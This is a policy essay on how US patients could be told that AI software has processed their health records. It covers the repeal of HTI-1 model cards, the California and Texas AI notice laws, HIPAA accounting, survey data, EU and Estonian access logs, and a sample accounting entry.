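ONC, the health technology office within HHS, runs the programme that certifies EHR software. Its 2024 rule, known as HTI-1, required certified software to supply 31 facts about any predictive tool it offered, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score. The requirement took effect in January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, lists what the facts covered:

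- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use, and the patients it was meant for;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer tested it, and how well it performed;
- plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

People in the industry call this collection of facts a model card. The requirement had a wide reach because more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians used certified software, according to HHS (2023), though not all of them used predictive tools.

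HHS intended the cards to help "clinical users" judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe. Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give access only to a limited set of identified users. Patients couldn't demand a card under HIPAA either, because a product description contains no PHI. They could read the summaries of risk management practices that HTI-1 required developers to publish online, but these described the companies' procedures.

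Some tools had no completed card. The requirement applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). If a hospital built its own model or bought one elsewhere, its EHR company didn't have to complete a card for it.

Even a patient who managed to see the sepsis model's card would learn nothing about her own stay, because the developer writes one card for the tool, whether the model scored her 480 times or never. A detailed card might list the training data as 200,000 adult admissions to three named hospitals between 2015 and 2019. A patient who first went to one of those hospitals in 2022 could rule out that her record was included, but one who stayed there in 2017 would know only that hers might be, which is about as much as she would learn from HIPAA's list of large research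 studies.

### The repeal of the model cards

In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, along with all the model card requirements. It finalised the rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The final version was much less sweeping, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 unchanged, Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But it still removed the model card requirements and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both requirements remain in force until 28 December.

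ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, and that compliance costs discouraged investment. According to Nonalgorithmic, it also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. ONC had also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI in the proposal, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. HHS expects the whole HTI-5 rule to save $1.55 billion, so that figure doesn't show what the cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software developers, welcomed the final rule without mentioning the cards specifically.

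A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software, not doctors at the bedside. That seems right. If doctors ignore the cards, ONC had a good reason to stop requiring software to display them during care, but it could have kept the information available to hospital committees, which still need it before they buy a tool.

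ONC's reliance on other rules is also shaky. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) explains that in 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from FDA regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. ONC's own *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024) told clinicians that the information required by HTI-1 could help them comply with the nondiscrimination rule. Hospitals that want that information will now have to negotiate for it. Fenwick's *HHS’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* advised providers to consider strengthening their own oversight of AI.

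Nonalgorithmic supports its case for the cards with records from WISeR, a six-state Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help screen requests for advance approval of care. The companies' pay depends partly on savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, bringing the total to 84 percent.

These figures are good evidence for outside checks on AI but weaker evidence for model cards, because HTI-1 covered certified EHR software, not Medicare's contractors. The figures became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A Texas patient couldn't tell from them how the AI had handled her own request.

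HTI-5's treatment of audit logs may matter more to patients than the loss of the cards, because an audit log is often the only record that software opened a particular patient's chart. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the proposal would also have removed the criterion for audit reports. Pennic reports that the final rule preserved the basic privacy and security requirements, so certified EHRs presumably still have to be able to produce these reports.

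### What HHS asked the public about AI

In the month it proposed HTI-5, HHS also asked in the Federal Register for ideas on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care. Comments were due by 23 February 2026. HHS especially wanted to hear from people who build, buy or want to use AI tools for clinical settings, according to ASTP/ONC's *HHS Wants Your Ideas to Accelerate AI in Clinical Care*.

HHS's request for information focused on regulation, payment and research. According to Katten's *6 Things Healthcare Leaders Need to Know About HHS's New AI RFI*, it listed privacy, liability and security among the legal difficulties with AI tools that aren't medical devices. It doesn't seem to have covered the accounting of disclosures.

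HHS received more than 7,000 comments and discussed them at an online event in June. According to The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI*, officials reported broad agreement on three industry requests: better coordination between HHS agencies, help with introducing and governing AI, and guidance on which tools work well. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, told HHS that these businesses were adopting AI but still faced significant barriers.

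All this would help organisations choose and run AI systems, which might make care safer for patients. But a hospital could have excellent guidance on sepsis models and still not tell patients that it uses one.

EPIC, a privacy group, wanted HHS to put protecting patients ahead of speeding up AI adoption. In one of its examples, an insurer suddenly refuses to pay for a child's treatment, and the parents don't know that the insurer uses AI to pick out costly claims for denial. EPIC points out that HIPAA already applies to AI. But because this use is for payment, the insurer can comply with HIPAA without telling the parents about it.

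HHS has since worked mainly on AI adoption. The HIPAA Journal lists a project to develop AI agents that manage heart disease, a competition for AI tools to help caregivers, and FDA efforts to clarify which products the agency regulates. HTI-5 and the Privacy Rule amendments followed in the autumn, and neither appears to give patients a right to know that AI has processed their records.

### Notices in California and Texas

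HIPAA generally lets states set stricter privacy protections for patients. The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA, Healthcare Data, and Artificial Intelligence* says health care organisations must also follow state AI laws. California has one law that requires notices to patients about AI in their care, and Texas has two.

| | California AB 3030 | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
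| What triggers the notice | Generative AI produces a message to a patient about her health | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on her record | A provider uses AI in health care, though the law may cover only public bodies |
| What it must say | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a person | That the practitioner uses AI | That the patient is interacting with AI |
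| When | With the message | Not specified | By the date of the first treatment |
| Exceptions | Administrative messages, and messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed | None specifically for the notice | In an emergency, notice can come later |

California's law, the most precise of the three, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. A letter or email must carry the disclaimer at the top, an online chat must show it throughout, and a recorded voice message must give it at the start and end. If a patient asks through her portal whether to stop taking a medicine and AI answers on its own, the answer must include the disclaimer. No disclaimer is required if a doctor reads and approves the answer first.

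This exception gives clinics a good reason to have someone check each reply. But Biro and colleagues found that doctors often miss errors in AI drafts. A patient who receives a faulty message that a doctor has approved won't know that AI wrote it.

The California law also doesn't cover AI that never writes to patients, so it doesn't require a hospital that runs a sepsis model on every patient to notify them.

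Under Texas's SB 1188, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must both review the records it helps create and tell the patient about the AI. A sepsis score that a doctor relies on would probably count as diagnostic use. An AI scribe that only writes up the conversation probably wouldn't, though one that also suggested diagnoses would. The state attorney general can seek penalties from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for some deliberate violations committed for financial gain.

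The law doesn't specify how or when to tell patients. A hospital might argue that it complies by stating in its admission form that its clinicians may use AI to help with diagnosis. Every patient would get the same statement, so none would know whether AI had played a part in their own diagnosis. The law would be much more useful to patients if it required practitioners to mention AI at the visit where they used it.

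HB 149, a broader law on AI, is unclear about who must notify patients. Its main notice requirement applies to government agencies whose AI systems interact with consumers. A later paragraph requires the "provider of the service or treatment" to give that notice when AI is used in health care. This could mean every provider in Texas or only public ones, such as county hospitals. The narrower reading fits the text a little better because the paragraph refers back to the agencies' notice, but a private clinic risks little by giving notice anyway. It is also unclear whether patients "interact" with a model that reads their charts in the background.

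All three laws appear to be in force in December 2026, despite federal pressure on state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify especially burdensome ones, including any that force companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment.

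An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes a court or Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed an override since. No court appears to have blocked any of these three laws. A law requiring a short factual notice is probably easier to defend than one that controls how companies build their models.

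### How the notices compare with an accounting

| | About the individual patient? | Looks backwards? | Names recipients? | Covers training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA accounting | Yes | Yes, six years | Yes | Only some disclosures, mainly for research |
| HTI-1 model card | No | No | No | Describes the data, but not whose it was |
| California AB 3030 | Yes, for one message | No | No | No |
| Texas SB 1188 | Perhaps only in general terms | Not required | No | No |
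| Texas HB 149 | Perhaps only in general terms | Not required | No | No |

An accounting gives far more detail about each event, but it omits nearly all everyday AI use. The state laws cover some of that use because they don't depend on HIPAA's distinction between uses and disclosures. If a Houston doctor uses an AI model on the hospital's own computers to help diagnose a patient, the accounting won't include it, but SB 1188 requires the doctor to tell the patient.

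However, the notices don't identify who received the patient's information. They don't have to name the product, its vendor or the cloud company that runs it. A model card names the developer, but the developer may never have received the patient's chart, since the hospital could be running the model itself.

The notice laws also don't let a patient ask later for a list of the times providers used AI in her care. Suppose a hospital misses a woman's sepsis in March, and in December she wonders whether an AI model was involved. If nobody told her at the time, she has nothing to request under the notice laws. She could request her records under HIPAA, but she would have to guess what to ask for.

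The largest gap in these rules concerns the use of patient records to train AI. A developer can use the records of people who haven't seen a doctor in years, so a notice given at the time of treatment would miss them. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Like a model card, the summary describes the data as a whole, so a patient can't use it to find out whether her own record was included.

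The state notices are probably most useful for prompting patients to use the rights they already have under HIPAA. A patient whose doctor mentions a diagnostic model knows to ask the hospital for the score, and may be able to ask before the vendor deletes related material.

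## How could patients be told about AI use of their records?

Patients could be told about AI use through an itemised list, a public register, or a request for permission beforehand. Most Americans say in polls that they want to know, and the European Union has passed a law that will let patients see who has opened their records. Training on de-identified data is the hardest use to report, because the developer doesn't know whose records it has.

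### What patients say they want

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Seventy-two percent said it was extremely or very important that providers tell them about using AI in their care. When asked about specific tasks, about 81 percent wanted to know if AI helped make a diagnosis or analyse a scan, 72 percent if it took notes during an appointment, and 56 percent if it scheduled one.

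Sixteen percent of respondents thought a provider had ever used AI in their care, 37 percent said none had, and 46 percent weren't sure. Many of the 37 percent are probably wrong, since most US hospitals were using predictive AI in 2024.

A November 2025 survey, described in the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, let people choose between giving permission each time, receiving notice each time, and neither. *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare*, a summary by the polling company Verasight, gives a sample of 1,000 for the question on clinical uses.

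| Use of AI | Permission each time | Notice only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatments or diagnosing | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Taking notes or writing visit summaries | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Billing or scheduling | 45% | 39% | 16% |

Respondents probably took "each time" to mean something like agreeing to a scan. If a model scored a patient every 15 minutes, the patient would have to give permission 480 times in a five-day stay, which few people would want to do.

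Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 2,021 US adults in mid-2023. When asked how true it was that notice of AI use was important to them, 62.7 percent chose "very true" and 4.8 percent chose "not at all true". The average answer was 3.39 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.15 in an earlier study that asked about notice of health information use in general. The AI survey included a video about AI in health care, which may account for some of the difference.

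Saying you want to be told takes no effort, so these figures don't show how many people would read what they were sent. The evidence suggests that patients prefer short disclosures. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, a 2025 study, found that disclosing AI's role in a doctor's message didn't greatly reduce patients' satisfaction. Participants preferred the shortest of the disclosure statements offered, which said that the doctor wrote the message "with the support of automated tools". This wording is easy to read, but it doesn't tell patients whether the doctor wrote the advice or only approved it.

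Smaller studies suggest that patients care more about explanations when AI affects a decision. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 31 of 42 participants thought it was important for a provider to explain how an AI result had led to a decision, and 28 wanted a part in deciding whether to use AI. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of hospital patient councils agreed strongly that all patients should be informed about AI (an average of 4.48 out of 5) but were neutral on whether patients need an opt-out (3.33). Nearly all the council members were white and most had degrees, so their views may not be typical.

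### What scholars and advocates have written

Recent writing on HIPAA and AI concentrates on consent, de-identification and the limits of the law's reach, with much less on accounting of disclosures. Tovino's 2025 primer comes closest to covering it. Tovino lists access and accounting among five individual rights and asks whether patients may see the notes that AI writes about them, but then analyzes notices, requests for restrictions, and amendments instead.

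*Patient Records to Client Files* (Brown, 2026) compares doctors with lawyers. Brown, a law student, points out that the American Bar Association expects lawyers to explain an AI tool's risks when they need a client's consent to use it, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Brown would have HIPAA require patients' direct consent before vendors use confidential information for purposes such as research. Brown also proposes a right to information about how third parties use patient data, a right to sue, and limits or a ban on research using de-identified data.

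The comparison is limited because a lawyer can talk to each client, while a hospital training a model on 200,000 past admissions would have to find people it last saw years ago. Brown also treats HIPAA as giving patients no right to information about third-party uses. This is correct for de-identified data but overstated for PHI, since the accounting covers some of those disclosures. Brown makes a stronger argument for a right to sue, citing a 2020 OCR report in which breach investigations took an average of 329 days against a target of 180.

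Geoghegan, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond HIPAA*, a January 2026 report from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that HIPAA's main limits are "limitations of scope", meaning that it covers too few organisations and too little of the health data now in circulation. They want laws that restrict companies to the data they need to provide a service, and a ban on selling sensitive health data. This diagnosis fits consumer apps well but hospital AI less well, because HIPAA already applies to the hospital and its vendor and still doesn't require either to tell patients that AI is being used on their records.

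The report's chapter on AI, which EPIC also sent to HHS, calls for telling patients about any AI use in the course of care, explaining the basis for any final decision, and giving them a clear way to appeal. The passage is mainly about insurers and doesn't specify how detailed the notice should be.

### A list drawn from the logs

Congress ordered an itemised list of disclosures in 2009, and HHS could still implement it by having EHRs record disclosures automatically. Patient Privacy Rights, an advocacy group founded by the psychiatrist Deborah Peel, has long pressed for a full electronic accounting. Such a list is appealing because a patient can see what happened to her own record.

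AI vendors may also be easier to track than people. Hospitals' systems couldn't distinguish uses from disclosures in 2010, but an outside AI service connects to the EHR through an interface with a known owner. A hospital could label the connection as a disclosure once, during setup, and the software could then count every transfer. HHS could start with these connections and leave the harder cases for later.

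The main objection is that the 2009 law covers only disclosures, so a hospital could avoid the paperwork by running the same model in-house, and patients would learn less. HHS's 2011 proposal also covered internal uses, but it drew objections, partly because it would have told patients by name which staff had viewed their records.

The EU's Court of Justice reached a compromise on naming staff in a 2023 case about a Finnish bank employee, also a customer, who wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his account. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the colleagues' names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Even then, the court would weigh the colleagues' own rights. A similar rule would suit AI use of patient records quite well, because the software has no privacy to protect and a patient rarely needs to know which nurse was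 on duty when it ran.

### Access logs in Europe and Estonia

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, gives patients a right much like the access report that HHS abandoned. They will be able to see which health care provider or person accessed their electronic data, when, and which data. The information must be free and stay available for at least three years. Member states can restrict this right in exceptional cases, for example where disclosure would endanger a health professional.

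Under the European regulation, the right applies to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions from March 2029, and to medical images, test results and discharge reports from March 2031. The regulation also requires manufacturers to build a logging component into EHR systems, whereas HHS in 2011 relied on logs that may not have existed.

The right doesn't always reveal AI use. It covers access through the official service that health professionals use to view patients' data, so a sepsis model working inside one hospital's own system may never appear in the entries. The entries also don't have to give a purpose. A patient might see that a hospital opened her test results at 3.15 a.m. without learning that software did it or why.

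Estonia already shows patients such a log. Its national health information system opened in 2008, and health care providers must send it their main records. Patients sign in to a web portal with their national electronic identity and see who has looked at their data. They can also block access to particular documents or to everything. The data protection authority has fined health workers who looked at records out of curiosity, which suggests that the log is backed by enforcement.

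Usage figures for the log are hard to find, so Estonia is better evidence that a log is feasible than that people want one. A log is also easier to provide in Estonia, where about 1.4 million people share one central system and one form of digital identity. An American patient with three hospitals and two insurers would need five logs. Estonia's log mostly covers the central system, so it also misses software that runs inside a hospital.

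### Categories instead of names

A shorter accounting could list the kinds of recipients and purposes, such as "AI software companies, to help write visit notes". California's consumer privacy law similarly requires businesses to tell consumers, on request, the categories of third parties to which they disclose personal information. The law mostly doesn't apply to PHI, but Brown cites it as a model for HIPAA.

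Categories take little work because a hospital can write them once, give nearly the same answer to everyone who used a particular department, and leave them unchanged when a vendor switches cloud companies. A category is enough for a patient who only wants to know whether AI handled her notes.

Naming only the categories of recipients doesn't help a patient who wants to act on the answer. The EU's Court of Justice considered this problem in a 2023 case, after the Austrian postal service told a man only that it had passed his data to advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties, among others. The court held that he was entitled to the recipients' names unless the postal service couldn't identify them or his request was clearly unfounded or excessive. It reasoned that he needed the names to check that his data was accurate and lawfully handled, and to ask recipients to correct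 or erase it.

Under HIPAA, the case for naming recipients is a little weaker, because American patients have fewer rights against them. But patients still need to know a company's name to recognise it in a news report about a breach. Another California statute that Brown mentions, the "Shine the Light" law, does require businesses to name recipients, though only those that received the data for direct marketing.

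### Registers and fuller notices

Tovino proposes that HHS require notices of privacy practices to include examples of AI use. These notices already have to give examples of how an organisation uses PHI, but none of the examples the primer quotes from the notice of a hospital in Norman, Oklahoma, involves AI. Under the proposal, patients might read that radiologists use AI to help with diagnosis, that software will listen to their appointments and summarise them, or that their insurer uses AI to review and deny claims. They could also learn that technology companies receive their de-identified data and may be able to re-identify it.

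A common objection to privacy notices is that few people read them and everyone gets the same one. A public register could hold more detail. Since 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki have published registers of the algorithms their city governments use, describing each system's purpose and data. A hospital's register could list every AI tool that reads patients' charts, along with its vendor, its dates of use, which patients it covers, and whether the vendor may train on the data.

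For tools that run on everybody, such a register would be nearly as informative as a personal log. If it shows that a sepsis model has scored every adult inpatient since February 2025, a woman admitted in March 2025 can conclude that the model scored her. She can then request her scores under the right of access. The hospital wouldn't have to track anything about individual patients. The technology inventory that HHS proposed for the Security Rule would supply much of the register's content.

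A register of AI tools works less well when clinicians choose whether to use them. It can show that some doctors at a clinic use an AI scribe, but not whether a particular patient's doctor used one in July. It also gives patients little information about whether their records were used to train AI, unless the developer took every record from a stated period. Hospitals would have to keep the register current, which is a burden when vendors keep adding AI features to products the hospitals already own.

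### Permission for secondary use

The best argument for asking patients before training AI on their records is that telling them afterward has limited value, since a record usually can't practically be removed from the model. EPIC wants hospitals to train AI on a patient's de-identified data only with separate and explicit consent, not through a clause in the standard admission form. It cites failures of de-identification, including a set of chest X-rays in which Google's team had missed images showing patients' jewellery.

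HIPAA already requires a patient's permission for uses outside its listed purposes. Tovino calls this requirement "the biggest hurdle" for people who want more data sharing and "the armor" for those who want to protect data. But most AI training projects can avoid it by qualifying as health care operations, getting a waiver, or using de-identified data.

Patients can already ask a doctor not to use an AI scribe, or an insurer not to use AI on their claim, though the organisation can usually refuse. But Tovino notes that a provider must agree if a patient pays the whole bill herself and asks it not to send the details to her insurer. This keeps the details of the visit out of the insurer's software, but most patients can't afford it.

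David Larson and colleagues at Stanford made the opposing case in the journal *Radiology* in 2020. They argued that once clinical data has served a patient's care, it should be treated as a public good and used to benefit future patients. Under their proposal, hospitals wouldn't need consent where it is prohibitively costly, provided they protect privacy, follow strict ethical rules, and don't sell the data for profit or give one company exclusive access. Many commercial arrangements would not meet these conditions.

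Requiring consent can also make the data less representative. Healthcare Management's *Most people open to sharing health data to develop AI* describes UK polling in which 16 percent of people in the highest social group didn't want any of their health data used to develop AI, compared with 39 percent in the lowest. If all of them refused, developers would have fewer records from poorer patients, and models might work worse for those patients. Better safeguards might persuade some of these people to agree, but a rule that overrides their refusal would give them good reason to distrust the hospital.

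Whether records are included by default probably matters more than how patients are told. *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism* describes a German telephone survey of about 1,000 people on sharing their electronic records for research. In the survey, 43.4 percent were willing and 22.6 percent were opposed, which leaves about a third with no firm view. Most of that third would presumably be included in the data under an opt-out but missing if researchers needed consent.

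An opt-out is fair only if patients know about it. In *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, participants supported an opt-out for training AI on large de-identified data sets, provided the process was transparent and patients had enough opportunity to opt out. The eight UK focus groups in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* trusted universities more than companies and preferred sharing data for a specific purpose, but they could accept a commercial partner if the benefit to patients was clear. An American hospital that mentions research in one line of its admission form would meet few of these conditions.

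The European Health Data Space will let people opt out of having their health data reused, under rules separate from those for its access log. Researchers and companies will apply to national bodies for permits to use the data, including to train and test AI. They will work in secure computing environments, using anonymised data where that is enough and coded data otherwise. The national bodies must publish who received access to which data and for what purpose. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, but those for genomic data and some other types start applying in 2031.

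Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds. But an opt-out affects only permits granted afterwards, so it won't remove anyone's data from a model already in training. Countries may also override opt-outs for some public purposes. Like HIPAA's list of large studies, the published permits let a patient see that a company used her country's hospital data, but not whether her own record was included.

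### Leaving the right as it is

The American Hospital Association and most of the other providers and insurers that answered HHS opposed a broader right to an accounting. They argued that few patients ask for the current list of disclosures and that every organisation has to pay for the tracking, and this reasoning still applies to AI. HHS has never formally adopted their position, but it has not broadened the right either.

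In the focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, physicians warned that required disclosure of AI use could overwhelm patients and add to administrative work. One medical data specialist asked whether a surgeon should also need permission for each type of suture, or have to disclose looking something up in the middle of the night. Patient advocates in the same study wanted patients to be told at the point of care, particularly when AI affects a diagnosis or treatment plan.

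The suture comparison is a good argument against asking permission for every tool, but a weaker one against keeping a record that patients can consult later, because a surgeon's notes normally describe the operation. Low demand is also a poor guide when almost half of adults don't know whether anyone has used AI in their care.

The cost estimates are also worth revisiting, because current AI agents could probably do much of the work of turning raw logs into a readable report cheaply. However, the agents would have to read the patient's logs, and they can't recover a purpose that nobody recorded. The cost of collecting data from hundreds of vendors would also remain.

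### A sample entry

An accounting that covered AI could combine these approaches by giving each tool one summary entry instead of listing every run. The example below is for a patient whom a vendor's sepsis model scored during a five-day stay.

| Field | What the patient reads | Could a hospital fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Sepsis warning software, version 4.2 | The name, yes; the version may need the vendor |
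| Purpose | To warn nurses early about a dangerous reaction to infection | Yes, written once for all patients |
| Dates | 3 to 8 May 2026, every 15 minutes, 480 times | Usually, if the software has its own account |
| Information read | Your age, vital signs and blood test results | Yes for a fixed model; much harder for an AI agent |
| Result | Two scores triggered alerts, and a nurse examined you both times | Only by matching the model's output with nursing notes |
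| Recipients | The software company and the cloud company it hires | The first, yes; the second may need the vendor |
| Copies kept | The company deletes its copy after 30 days | From the contract, if the company keeps to it |
| Training | The company may train on de-identified data from this hospital, which may include yours | The permission, yes; whether it used this record, often not |

A hospital with well-organised contracts and logs could complete perhaps half of these fields without help. The result field would take the most work and would probably interest the patient most. A hospital could begin by reporting only the number of alerts, which should be in the model's output, and leaving out what the nurse did.

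The entry is also too long for many readers, since patients in the messaging study strongly preferred brevity. It could open with two plain sentences: "Software checked you for signs of sepsis 480 times during your stay. It alerted a nurse twice." Anyone who wanted more could open the full table. Most of the wording is simple enough, but "de-identified" would need an explanation, and "may include yours" could worry people without giving them anything to act on. Hospitals would need to test the entry with patients before HHS made it standard.

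The entry is weakest for de-identified data, because neither the present accounting nor the 2009 extension would cover its transfer. But whoever removes the identifiers is still handling PHI and knows at that point whose records are being included. HHS could require a note of that step, such as "In June 2026 the hospital included your record, without your name, in a data set for this company." Because this step is a use, not a disclosure, HHS would have to rely on its broader HIPAA authority, as it did in 2011.

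That would give patients a definite answer about the first transfer, but at a small risk to their privacy. The hospital would have to keep a list of everyone in the data set, and a thief who obtained both the list and the data could identify patients more easily. The entry would also cover only the first recipient. If that company sold the data to another developer, it couldn't tell the patients, because it wouldn't know who they were.
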